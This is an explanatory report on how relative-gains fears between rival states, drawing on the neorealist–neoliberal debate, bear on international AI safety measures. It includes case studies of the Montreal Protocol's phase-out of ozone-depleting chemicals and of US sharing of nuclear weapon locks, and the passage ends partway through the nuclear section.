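# Which AI Safety Measures Raise Relative-Gains Fears Between Rival States

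## When a partner's larger gain stops a state from cooperating

In the study of international relations, relative gains are what a state gets from a deal compared with what its partner gets, while absolute gains are what it gets compared with having no deal. A trade agreement may make two countries richer, yet one may refuse it because the other would gain more. Relative-gains fear is the fear that a partner will later use its larger gain against the state, even if that partner keeps every promise in the deal.

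AI safety measures are steps that governments and developers take to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some are modest, such as a telephone line for reporting accidents. Others would restrain the technology itself, such as a cap on the computing power a company may use to train a model. Many of these measures would protect people better if the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, both adopted them. But the two countries are military and economic rivals, so each has reason to ask how a measure would affect its position. Scholars have written little that ranks AI safety measures by the relative-gains fear they arouse, so any ranking has to rest on judgement guided by criteria. The best source for those criteria is the debate between neorealist and neoliberal institutionalist political scientists, which ran through the 1980s and 1990s and took most of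 its examples from tariffs and missiles.

### Anarchy and the fear of cheating

Both schools begin from anarchy, which in international relations means that no government stands above the states, not that there is disorder. Oye explained in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, because no higher authority can hold them to their word. Anarchy still allows a good deal of order, and Oye counted arms control and tariff truces among its results, alongside arms races and trade wars. But it makes cooperation harder, even for states that are satisfied with the status quo, as Jervis noted in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

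Neoliberal institutionalists hold that states mainly pursue their own gains, and that the main danger under anarchy is that a partner will secretly break the deal. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), the school's central text, accepts the realists' premises about what motivates states and tries to show that their pessimism about mutually beneficial cooperation does not follow.

The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The political scientist Steven Miller gives an example in a teaching essay, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025). If both players cooperate, each loses 1. If both defect, each loses 5. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 10. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would lose less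 if they cooperated. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 if both always defect and 3 if both always cooperate.

Players can sustain cooperation if they play repeatedly and do not know which round will be the last. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. A player who defects today saves 1 now and loses an extra 4 in every later round. Cooperation can then last if each player values the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one, which is not demanding. But each player must also notice when the other has defected.

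Institutions are lasting sets of rules among states, often with an organisation attached, such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war system of trade rules. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) argue that institutions supply information, make agreements easier to reach and make commitments more believable. Governments tend to assume the worst when they know little about what a partner is doing, so Keohane and Martin apply the argument to military matters as well as to trade.

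The record of negotiations suggests that fear of cheating blocks agreements less often than one might expect from the theory. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, drew on studies of trade, finance and arms talks and found that negotiators spent much more effort on who would make the concessions than on who might break the agreement. One of those studies, by Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, covered the 1978 Bonn summit on economic policy and found little sign that mutual fear of reneging had held up the talks. In the Kennedy Round of GATT talks, the key concessions came only in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out.

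Fearon acknowledges that this evidence is biased. Governments seldom open serious talks on a deal that they believe no one could enforce, so a study of actual talks will miss the cases in which the fear of cheating was strongest. The record still shows that hard bargaining over terms is a separate obstacle, one that can look like relative-gains fear from the outside. When states expect to deal with each other for many years, cheating becomes less attractive because the punishment lasts longer, but holding out for better terms becomes more worthwhile because the deal lasts longer too.

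### Grieco's formula

Neorealists hold that states without a common government must guard their position relative to others. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded the school, argued that insecure states considering cooperation for mutual gain have to ask who will gain more, because a partner that gains disproportionately might use the surplus to damage or destroy them. Perfect monitoring would remove the fear of cheating but not this worry, since a state can fall behind even when both sides honour an agreement.

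In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Joseph Grieco (1988) used Waltz's point against the neoliberals. He argued that they had misread what realists mean by anarchy, and so had missed one of the two ways it keeps states from cooperating. He called states "defensive positionalists" whose basic aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. Such a state will stay out of or leave an arrangement if its partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gains are large.

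Grieco put the idea into a formula for a state's utility, which is the value that it places on an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

A state's utility from a deal is V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Suppose a deal gives the state 3 and its partner 5. At k = 1 the utility is 3 − 2 = 1 and the state accepts, but at k = 2 it is 3 − 4 = −1 and the state refuses, even though the deal would leave it better off. The break-even point is k = V/(W − V), which here is 1.5. A narrower gap raises that point, so a state would refuse a deal of 3 against 3.5 only if its k were above 6.

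Under the same formula, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is harder to sustain. With k = 1 and Miller's numbers, payoffs stay the same when both players act alike, because there is no gap between them. But a player who defects against a cooperator now scores 10 instead of 0, because the other's loss of 10 counts as an advantage. The immediate benefit of defecting rises from 1 to 11, and the weight a player must give to the next round for cooperation to last rises from a fifth to almost three quarters. A concern for relative gains can therefore encourage cheating as well as prevent agreement. The fear of being cheated and the fear of a partner's larger gain remain distinct, but a government that feels one strongly has grounds to feel the other.

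Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that Grieco's formula does not match his own description of state behaviour. Grieco wrote that a state refuses whenever it expects its partner to gain more, but under the formula a state with a low k accepts some very unequal deals. Lieshout's example is a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. At k = 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. One could answer that the formula is the better statement, because it allows for states that care about gaps but also care about their own gains.

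Lieshout's more serious complaint is that Grieco paid too little attention to what happens if there is no deal. A state may resent that an ally will profit far more from their alliance and still join it, if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. V is then enormous because the status quo is so bad. This matters for AI safety because the strongest arguments for cooperation are about disasters that would leave every country worse off. A government would count avoiding such a disaster as part of its own gain if it took the danger seriously, but would otherwise see mostly its partner's larger gain.

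The formula also rewards a state for being ahead. If the state gains 3 and its partner gains 1, utility at k = 1 is 5, more than the state's own gain. The state would also accept a deal that cost it 1 and cost its partner 3, since −1 + 2 = 1. This fits poorly with the view that states defend their position, and a purely defensive version would apply k only to gaps in the partner's favour. But Grieco intended this reward. He wrote that favourable gaps add to a state's utility, though he treated unfavourable ones as more important. The reward matters for AI because a government may support a safety measure precisely because it would slow a rival more, and the rival will suspect this.

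### The evidence from trade

Grieco tested his argument in *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), a study of the trade codes that came out of the Tokyo Round, the GATT negotiations of the 1970s. The codes dealt with non-tariff barriers, such as product standards or rules that reserve government contracts for domestic firms. Some codes worked better than others when the United States and the European Community carried them out, and Grieco traced much of the difference to European worry that the Americans would gain more. The case was a hard test for his theory because the two sides were military allies with a strong common interest in trade.

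Fearon agreed that the Americans and Europeans had bargained hard for relative advantage, but he saw little evidence that either feared military threats or economic extortion by the other. Grieco himself seems to have accepted that military considerations were not at issue. A government that worries about its high-technology firms only because it wants them to prosper is concerned with absolute gains in the long run. Fearon counts the worry as a relative-gains fear only if the government fears that its partner will one day use its advantage to coerce it.

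His definition of a relative-gains problem also requires that at least one state would refuse to cooperate under every possible division of the benefits, because it fears what the other would later do with its added strength. If both states would accept some division, they have a bargaining problem, which a concession elsewhere might settle. A true relative-gains problem arises because, under anarchy, nobody could enforce a state's promise not to exploit the strength it gains.

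If Fearon is right, the Tokyo Round codes are weak evidence that relative-gains fear is common. But they are not evidence that it is rare between real adversaries. Fearon found no live fear of military or economic coercion between the United States and the European Community, whereas that fear is present between the United States and China. Even so, some US-Chinese disputes over the terms of an AI agreement will be ordinary bargaining rather than relative-gains problems.

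### When a gap turns into power

Grieco's k stands for a state's sensitivity to gaps, but the formula doesn't explain where that sensitivity comes from. Neorealists seemed to assume that it was always high and neoliberals that it was close to zero, and neither side could refute the other while both relied on assumptions. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, proposed to resolve this by attributing states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences.

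In Powell's model, each state ultimately cares only about its own welfare, so relative gains matter to it only when war is a real option. The states first choose whether to cooperate economically and then whether to go to war. If the expected losses from war are low enough that a state might choose to fight, the state that gained more from cooperation can use its surplus to improve its chance of winning. Its partner foresees this and rejects an unequal deal. If the expected losses are too high for war to be worth fighting, the surplus poses no threat, and the partner accepts its own gain without minding the other's.

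Miller compares this with how economists study firms. A monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want profit, so economists explain their different prices by the market. Miller stresses that a state's concern for relative gains likewise needs explaining, and that it varies with the state's security. He also argues against taking too much reassurance from repeated games. If one player can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there may be no next round in which to retaliate.

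Grieco's formula still holds despite Powell's argument if k is redefined as the loss that each unit of the gap later causes the disadvantaged state, through lost wars or forced concessions. If k is 2, a deal that gives the state 3 and its partner 5 is bad on absolute grounds alone, because the state gains 3 now and loses 4 later. If the gap has no military or political use, k is zero and the deal is worth 3. Estimating k therefore requires judging what the partner could do with its lead.

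Some realists accept part of this. Keohane and Martin noted that John Mearsheimer, a prominent neorealist and their opponent in the 1995 exchange, had conceded that relative gains may matter less where defence has the advantage, for instance where both sides have nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so Powell's reasoning might suggest that neither need worry much about the other's gains from an AI agreement, unless a lead in AI could help one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. A lead could also matter without war, by giving the state ahead the means for economic coercion, which Fearon counts alongside military danger. Governments do not know how far a lead in AI would translate into either kind of power, so a cautious one will act as though k were high.

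Keohane and Martin go further, arguing that institutions can ease the fear of unequal gains as well as the fear of cheating. Institutions can disclose how gains are divided, help the parties even them out over time, and single out one acceptable bargain among several. Miller complains that "institutions matter" often explains as little in neoliberal writing as anarchy does in realist writing. Keohane and Martin's claim is most convincing where gains are easy to measure and transfer, as with tariffs or money. With AI, it is hard to see how an institution could show China how much military advantage the United States had gained from a given safety technique, let alone transfer some of that advantage to China.

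### How the number of states changes the result

Grieco's examples involve two parties, but the world has many states. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters less when there are more than two competitors. He added that even between two states, it has much less effect if their absolute payoffs do not already form a prisoner's dilemma.

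As a simple illustration, which is not Snidal's own model, suppose that two of n states make a deal that gives each of them 1 and the other states nothing, and that each state compares itself with the average of all the others. The partner's gain raises that average by 1/(n − 1), so each partner's relative position improves by 1 − 1/(n − 1). With two states the improvement is 0, because each partner's gain cancels the other's. With three states it is 0.5, because both partners have moved ahead of the third, so a state that cared only about its relative position would want the deal.

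The same method produces different results for other kinds of deal. The table shows how much one participant's position changes relative to the average of all other states.

| Number of states | Two states gain 1 each | A state gains 3, its partner 5 | Every state gains 1 | Two states give up 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
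| 11 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 | −0.9 |

The unequal deal, which gives the weaker state 3 and its partner 5, leaves the weaker state relatively worse off when they are the only two states, but becomes attractive to it as soon as there is one outsider. If it refused, it would fall behind all the other states that made such deals. The first two columns of results show the persuasive part of Snidal's argument.

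The other two show its limits. When every state gains, there are no outsiders to leave behind, so extra states make no difference. Essentially the same objection appears in the description of a research project on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds. According to that description, Snidal's model has only two states cooperating while others stay outside, and his conclusion fails for public goods among many states. A public good benefits everybody, including those who did nothing to provide it, and protection from a worldwide AI disaster would be one. If a public good helped one state by 3 and every other state by 5, the first would fall behind each of the others by 2, however many there were.

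The effect of having more states reverses when cooperation means mutual restraint, because two states that each give up 1 keep their positions relative to each other but lose ground to every state that gave up nothing. An agreement between the US and China to slow AI development would be an example, at least if other countries could catch up. The calculation leaves out any safety gained from the restraint, which could outweigh the loss of position.

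A plain average also treats all states as equally important, but American officials worry far more about Chinese gains than about Portuguese ones. If China carried 80 per cent of the weight in the three-state example, the American improvement would drop from 0.5 to 0.2, and if China carried all of it, the improvement would return to zero. Snidal allowed for something similar, since he expected relative gains to affect the pattern of cooperation where a few states are the most central. Keohane and Martin summarised him more boldly, as having shown that relative gains are unlikely to have much impact whenever more than two states are involved. Snidal's more careful wording fits AI better, because two countries lead the field and each treats the other as its main competitor.

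### Five questions for judging a measure

The debate narrowed the conditions under which a partner's larger gain should stop a state from cooperating, though neither school won. These conditions suggest five questions to ask about any AI safety measure. The list is this report's synthesis, and none of the authors proposed it. It leaves out the number of states because that depends more on the world at a given time than on the measure.

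1. Does the measure reduce the adopter's capability or speed? The question comes from Waltz and Grieco, for whom relative capability is the thing that states guard. A measure that costs nothing in capability leaves a rival little to exploit. One that slows the adopter raises the stakes even if the rival accepts the same limit, because each side then has more to gain by cheating and both may fall behind third countries. Lieshout's point about the status quo belongs here as well: the right comparison is with what would happen without the measure, and an AI system that its owner cannot control may add little to that owner's strength.

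2. Does it cost one rival more than another? This is Grieco's W − V applied to burdens. A rule can be identical on paper and unequal in effect. A cap on computing power, for example, would bind hardest on whichever country had more of it to use, while a freeze at present levels would fix the existing leader in place. An unequal burden does not by itself show that a relative-gains problem exists. On Fearon's definition, one has to ask whether different terms, or compensation in some other field, would make the measure acceptable to both.

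3. Can the resulting gap become military or bargaining power? Powell supplies the part about force, and Fearon extends it to economic extortion. A large gap that gives no one any leverage is harmless, while a small one in a technology close to weapons may be enough to sink an agreement. For AI this is usually the hardest of the five to answer, since the same improvement in a model's reliability could make a medical assistant safer and a targeting system more useful.

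4. Does a state benefit when its rival adopts the measure? The source of this question lies outside the debate over relative gains, in the economics of pollution. Pollution does not remain within national borders, as Finus (2004) notes in a review of environmental agreements, so a country that cuts its emissions protects its neighbours too, and rivals could both gain from phasing out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A safety measure has this kind of spillover if it prevents accidents that would reach other countries. A government then has a reason to want its rival to adopt the measure, and perhaps to help it do so. The benefit can also tempt each state to leave the expense to the other, which is a real obstacle but a different one from the fear of falling behind.

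5. Does checking compliance expose secrets? Keohane and Martin rely on information to calm the fear of cheating, and for many agreements that is a reasonable hope. But information about compliance may be hard to separate from information that is useful in a conflict. In the 1950s, Fearon recounts, Soviet leaders refused to let inspectors onto their territory, and one reason was that they did not believe American assurances that the inspectors would not spy. A measure that a state can verify from outside, or that needs no verification because each side would follow it anyway, avoids the difficulty. One that requires access to a rival's data centres or to the inner workings of its models does not, and there the cure for cheating fear can itself produce a relative gain for the side that learns more.

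## Why rivals agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s scientists began to suspect that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later decided to eliminate them. By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

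The countries that negotiated the phase-out were rivals in different senses. The United States and the Soviet Union were military adversaries, while the United States and the European Community were allies whose chemical companies competed for the same customers. Governments still compared their gains, arguing throughout the talks about who would profit and who would pay. They reached agreement because the danger seemed very large compared with the cost of removing it, and because most of their quarrels were about money and markets, which negotiators could address.

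### From spray cans to a treaty

Companies liked CFCs because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the chemicals' stability also made them dangerous. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift slowly up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Some CFCs last for more than a century, so the damage would continue long after production stopped.

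At the time, the United States used almost half of the world's CFCs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, recounts that American consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants in all but essential uses. The European Community relied mainly on voluntary codes, and Europe soon replaced the United States as the dominant source of emissions.

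When the US government began pressing for international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to ban CFC propellants, as it had already done. Americans would have gained protection at little or no extra cost, and Europeans would have paid for it. The British government was especially resistant. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, was one of the world's largest CFC producers, and CFC exports earned the country foreign currency.

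The first treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, did not mention CFCs. That year, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. Sunstein credits this "ozone hole" with transforming the politics of the negotiations. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Contrasting Approaches* (1999) that scientists had advised him not to rest his case on the hole because they could not yet rule out other causes, so he argued from theory and computer models instead. Both accounts could be right if the hole influenced public opinion more than it influenced the diplomats. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before firm evidence that CFCs were responsible emerged in March 1988.

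More than sixty countries attended the final meeting in Montreal, and 24 signed. The United States had wanted a 95 per cent cut and the Europeans a freeze. The two sides settled on halving CFCs by 1998 and freezing three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Japan and the Soviet Union had both opposed strong limits, but they joined the American side at Montreal and left the European Community isolated. The Americans had sought Soviet support partly through joint research between the two countries' space agencies.

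### How the protocol works

Benedick and his colleagues accepted modest first targets because they expected to tighten them. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) explained in an early economic review that the treaty directs its parties to reassess the controls as scientific, technical and economic information improves. Independent expert panels supply the assessments. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out several CFCs, and by the end of the decade the number of controlled chemicals had grown from 8 to more than 90.

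The treaty gives developing countries later deadlines. Under the original terms, they could increase their use of CFCs up to a set level for ten years to meet "basic domestic needs", and then had ten more years to halve it. Richer members pay into a Multilateral Fund, which began with about $400 million and covers poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The treaty also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined.

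The protocol now has 198 parties, including every UN member state. Much of the remaining work concerns CFC substitutes that have their own drawbacks. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties added them to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

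The parties still argue about money. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029, with $360 million of it new and $335 million carried over from earlier years. An expert panel had estimated that the Fund needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report from the talks. The International Institute for Sustainable Development reports that the previous budget, at just under $1 billion, was the largest ever. The campaign group EIA says American negotiators repeatedly said it had been too high.

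### What the United States stood to gain by acting alone

Within the Reagan administration, the EPA favoured strong controls and the budget office doubted them. The Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the dispute with a study concluding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost of controls. The EPA reached a similar conclusion. The economist Scott Barrett published the EPA's figures in *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), and Sunstein based much of his argument on them. The table shows these figures with forecasts of ozone loss that Sunstein also took from Barrett.

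| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the US | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits to the US | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits were mostly to health. The EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and 200,000 if CFCs were cut by 50 per cent.

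On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted. It did better by cutting CFCs whatever the others did, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma. It had no reason to cheat and little reason to fear cheating, since a partner's cheating would have reduced the American gain without turning it into a loss. Snidal expected relative gains to matter much less in situations like this.

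In Grieco's formula, k is a state's sensitivity to a partner's lead. Suppose that the United States phases out the chemicals alone and that a rival receives the same $1,373 billion benefit without spending anything. Because the benefits are equal, the rival's lead is the $21 billion that the United States spent. The United States would refuse to act only if k were above 64, meaning that it minded each dollar of the rival's lead more than 64 times as much as it valued a dollar of its own. If the benefit were only $30 billion at the same cost, it would refuse at any k above 0.43.

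Phasing out the chemicals benefited some countries more than others. Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, so India, for example, had less to gain than Europe or the United States. But these unequal health benefits gave governments little to fear, because preventing skin cancer gives a country little power over its rivals. Governments argued mostly about unequal costs, which fell on particular companies and on the budgets of poor countries.

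The estimates are open to question. Many of the benefits lay far in the future, so their size depended on how heavily the analysts discounted later lives. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, stresses that the comparison rested partly on an ethical principle of neutrality between generations. Sunstein acknowledges that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look good. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. But Sunstein's explanation requires only that officials believed the benefits were much larger than the costs, and an error would have to be enormous to close a gap of 65 to 1.

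Acting alone would still have left the ozone layer almost as depleted by 2100 as no action at all, because other countries' emissions would have grown. By the EPA's figures, the agreement added $2.2 trillion to the benefit for Americans at no further cost to them. A government that believed these figures had a strong reason to pay others to join, and the Fund's first $400 million was tiny by comparison.

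### Who would pay and who would profit

DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, disputed the science for years. But in 1986, around the time American companies were making progress on substitutes, it supported an international freeze on CFC emissions. European officials speculated that "U.S. producers had secretly developed substitutes" and that this explained President Reagan's support for strong controls. The suspicion was probably exaggerated, but it had some basis. Benedick recalls that replacements were unavailable for nearly all uses when countries signed. However, Sunstein thinks American producers likely expected an advantage over foreign competitors in the new chemicals, and the 1978 ban had given them an early reason to look for substitutes.

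The Europeans also had a lead to protect. In Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Benedick described company executives serving on official European delegations. His team came across a European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. He believed the companies mainly wanted to keep their market dominance and put off the cost of switching for as long as possible.

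The dispute was a bargaining problem by Fearon's definition, because the Europeans were willing to accept some terms, including a 50 per cent cut. Neither Benedick nor Sunstein suggests that the Europeans feared DuPont's profits would one day help the United States coerce them. The dispute faded as substitutes became a business in which European companies could also compete. ICI came to see commercial opportunities in the new chemicals, and in 1990 the European Community pressed for a clear timetable for further cuts.

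Agreement was also easier because no single company controlled the alternatives. Rival chemical producers jointly tested the toxicity of possible replacements, and some of their customers found ways to do without CFCs. AT&T and Northern Telecom, two telecommunications companies, developed methods of cleaning microchips that were cheaper and more effective than CFCs.

India and China had a different complaint. They pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." This argument was more about fairness than power, but it posed the same practical difficulty as a relative-gains fear. Poor countries would have to give up cheap chemicals just as they were starting to use more of them, and some had less to gain in health. Rich countries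 could not go ahead without them, because growing emissions elsewhere would eventually have outweighed their own cuts.

Some populous developing countries proposed limits based on population, which would have entitled them to a much larger share of CFC use. The industrialised countries refused, and offered time, money and technology instead. The Fund covered the extra costs of switching. Greenpeace invested in an East German company to develop CFC-free refrigerators, and German and Swiss aid programmes later distributed them in China and India. Developing countries then moved faster than the negotiators had expected, and by 1999 most were on course to phase out most of the chemicals well ahead of schedule.

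India expanded its CFC factories during the grace period, hoping to become the only supplier to developing countries as richer countries closed theirs. The plan failed because India's neighbours wanted the newer technology and stopped buying its CFCs. If good substitutes had taken longer to arrive, the grace period, which was meant to even out the burden, could have given India a large market.

The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont had warned that producers might move to countries that had not signed, so that members would bear the cost while outsiders took the business. Trade limits make such a move less attractive because a factory outside the treaty loses its customers in member countries. They also hurt countries that import the chemicals and stay out, and the harm grows as more countries join. Sunstein considers the trade sanctions a strong incentive to comply,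 though he thinks the United States had no incentive to defect. The sanctions probably mattered most where the domestic case for cutting CFCs was weak.

The case is weaker evidence about military rivals. The Soviet Union was a major producer, and CFCs and halons had military uses. Yet the objections Benedick reports from the Soviet, European and Japanese governments were that alternatives did not exist, cost too much or would not work. The superpowers had to find other chemicals for the same jobs, which is much easier than giving up a weapon. They also did not have to open secret sites to each other, because scientists can detect these gases in the open air. In 2026 the parties were discussing measurements of one gas, HFC-23, that differed from what countries had reported. However, gaps in the monitoring network can make it hard to tell where the emissions come from.

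### Ozone, trade and climate compared

Grundig (2006), in *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains*, tested whether relative gains explain why states cooperate more on some problems than on others. He modeled many states that care about relative gains and provide a good nobody can be excluded from, such as a stable climate or an intact ozone layer. He then built a comparable model for goods that states can withhold from outsiders, such as freer trade. Based on how cooperation varied with conditions in the models, he predicted that states would cooperate more on trade and ozone than on climate. The record matched this prediction, and after reviewing other explanations he concluded that neorealism applies to global warming.

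American officials faced a very different calculation in 1997, when governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Influential analyses suggested that the United States would gain little by complying alone, and would lose on balance even if every party complied. China and India had no obligation to cut their emissions. Barrett noted in 1998 that the United States was supposed to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level, although forecasts put them 4 per cent above it by 2000. President Clinton said he would not send the treaty to the Senate without "meaningful participation" from important developing countries, and President George W. Bush later rejected it as unfair and ineffective. It came into force in 2005 without the United States. Countries have made some progress since then. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*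 (2026), the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, said full implementation of current pledges would limit warming to about 2.6°C, compared with well over 4°C without UN-led cooperation. But the main political decision proposed at that year's climate conference failed to win consensus.

Sunstein explains the contrast between ozone and climate without relative gains. He argues that the United States joined the ozone agreement because it was clearly worth its cost and stayed out of the climate agreement because it did not seem to be. Grundig's explanation also predicts more cooperation on ozone, so that outcome does little to decide between them. The earlier arithmetic suggests why the two are hard to separate. A state will accept a measure worth 65 times its cost at almost any plausible k. If the benefit is only slightly larger than the cost, a mild concern about relative gains can prevent agreement,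 and if it is smaller, the state has reason to refuse even when k is zero.

Grundig's argument would be more clearly supported by a case where a state believed a climate agreement was worth the cost but rejected it because a rival would gain more. American complaints about China and India are ambiguous evidence. An agreement that left out the fastest-growing emitters would also have done less to protect the climate, so a government with no interest in relative gains could have made the same complaint.

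### When an AI measure would resemble ozone protection

The ozone comparison holds best for an AI measure that a government believes would be well worth adopting even if its rival did not adopt it. Even if researchers are convinced that a safeguard's benefits far outweigh its drawbacks, a modest worry about falling behind could deter officials who think those benefits are small or doubtful.

The adopter would also have to be able to do roughly what it did before. Refrigerators still kept food cold after manufacturers stopped using CFCs. A comparable AI measure would replace a dangerous way of building or running a system with a safer one that left the system about as capable. If the only safe alternative is a weaker system, the adopter loses capability, and a fund cannot easily compensate for that.

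States have less reason to fear a rival's gains when the rival cannot turn them into power. Fewer skin cancers in the Soviet Union did not threaten the United States, and a measure that prevented AI accidents from spreading across borders might be similarly harmless. The comparison is weaker for a technique that would also make a rival's weapons more reliable.

If an agreement burdens one country more than others, governments would need a safe way to compensate it. The ozone fund could help China make refrigerators without making it a more dangerous opponent. Compensation in AI might be advanced chips or technical expertise, which are among the things rivals least want to share. Extra time to comply would also be riskier than it was for ozone, since a country with a ten-year exemption from an AI limit could overtake those that had accepted the limit.

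Members of an AI safety agreement would need a way to stop outsiders from taking advantage of their restraint. Trade limits suited CFCs because CFCs are physical goods that countries could refuse to buy or sell. Such limits might also work for chips, but would be much harder to apply to software that anyone can download.

Governments agreed to the first cuts in CFCs before there was proof that the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, so they could also agree to AI measures before they are certain of the danger. But the CFC cuts cost little compared with the harm that officials expected. The more money or capability a country would have to give up for an AI measure, the more evidence its government is likely to want first.

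## Sharing nuclear locks and safety devices with rivals

The superpowers could replace the refrigerants and spray cans covered by the ozone negotiations without weakening their armed forces. Nuclear safety devices are a harder test of relative-gains fear because they are built into the weapons that rivals aim at each other. The United States has still explained such devices to its main adversary, while refusing them to other countries that seemed to need them just as much.

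### What the devices do

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A switch inside the weapon keeps the arming circuit open until someone enters the right code. An environmental sensing device guards mainly against accidents. It stops the weapon from arming until it detects the physical conditions of normal use, which for a missile warhead are violent acceleration, free fall and deceleration, in that order. A fire in a lorry carrying the warhead would not produce that sequence, and a thief would need the missile as well as the warhead to produce it.

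The United States developed permissive action links (PALs) because it did not fully control its own weapons. Around 1960, American inspectors at allied airfields in Germany and Turkey found aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in the cockpits and a single young American sentry guarding them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). After a review by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, he chose the widest of Wiesner's five options, at an estimated cost of $23.4 million. Wiesner thought the available locks would protect against a deranged individual and deter soldiers from acting without orders. But they could not make a weapon useless to a foreign power that captured it, which would require the weapon to destroy itself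 when someone tried to bypass the lock.

A rival's nuclear weapons, like a state's own, could explode by accident or be used without authorization. Threatening retaliation can deter a rival government, but it cannot prevent an electrical fault and may not stop a deranged officer. The victim of an accident might also mistake it for an attack and fire back. Each side therefore benefits from the other's locks, which do not increase a weapon's range or explosive power.

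Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined when the United States acted on this interest. His *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) uses archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases. For each case, the table gives the state of relations and the recipient's position under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because both matter for other explanations. The treaty recognises only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states.

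| Recipient | Devices | American decision | Relations with the US | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared | Crises over Berlin and Cuba | Treaty did not yet exist |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld | Strained after Tiananmen, then uneven | Recognised nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld | Sanctions, then partnership from late 2001 | Outside the treaty and not recognised |
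| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared | Cooperative, later cooler | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |

### Telling the Soviet Union about locks

American officials shared the early devices mostly by describing them. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described PALs in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. The subject came up again with Soviet scientists at a meeting in Chicago and at the 1963 conference of Pugwash, an informal international network of scientists and public figures working to reduce the risk of war.

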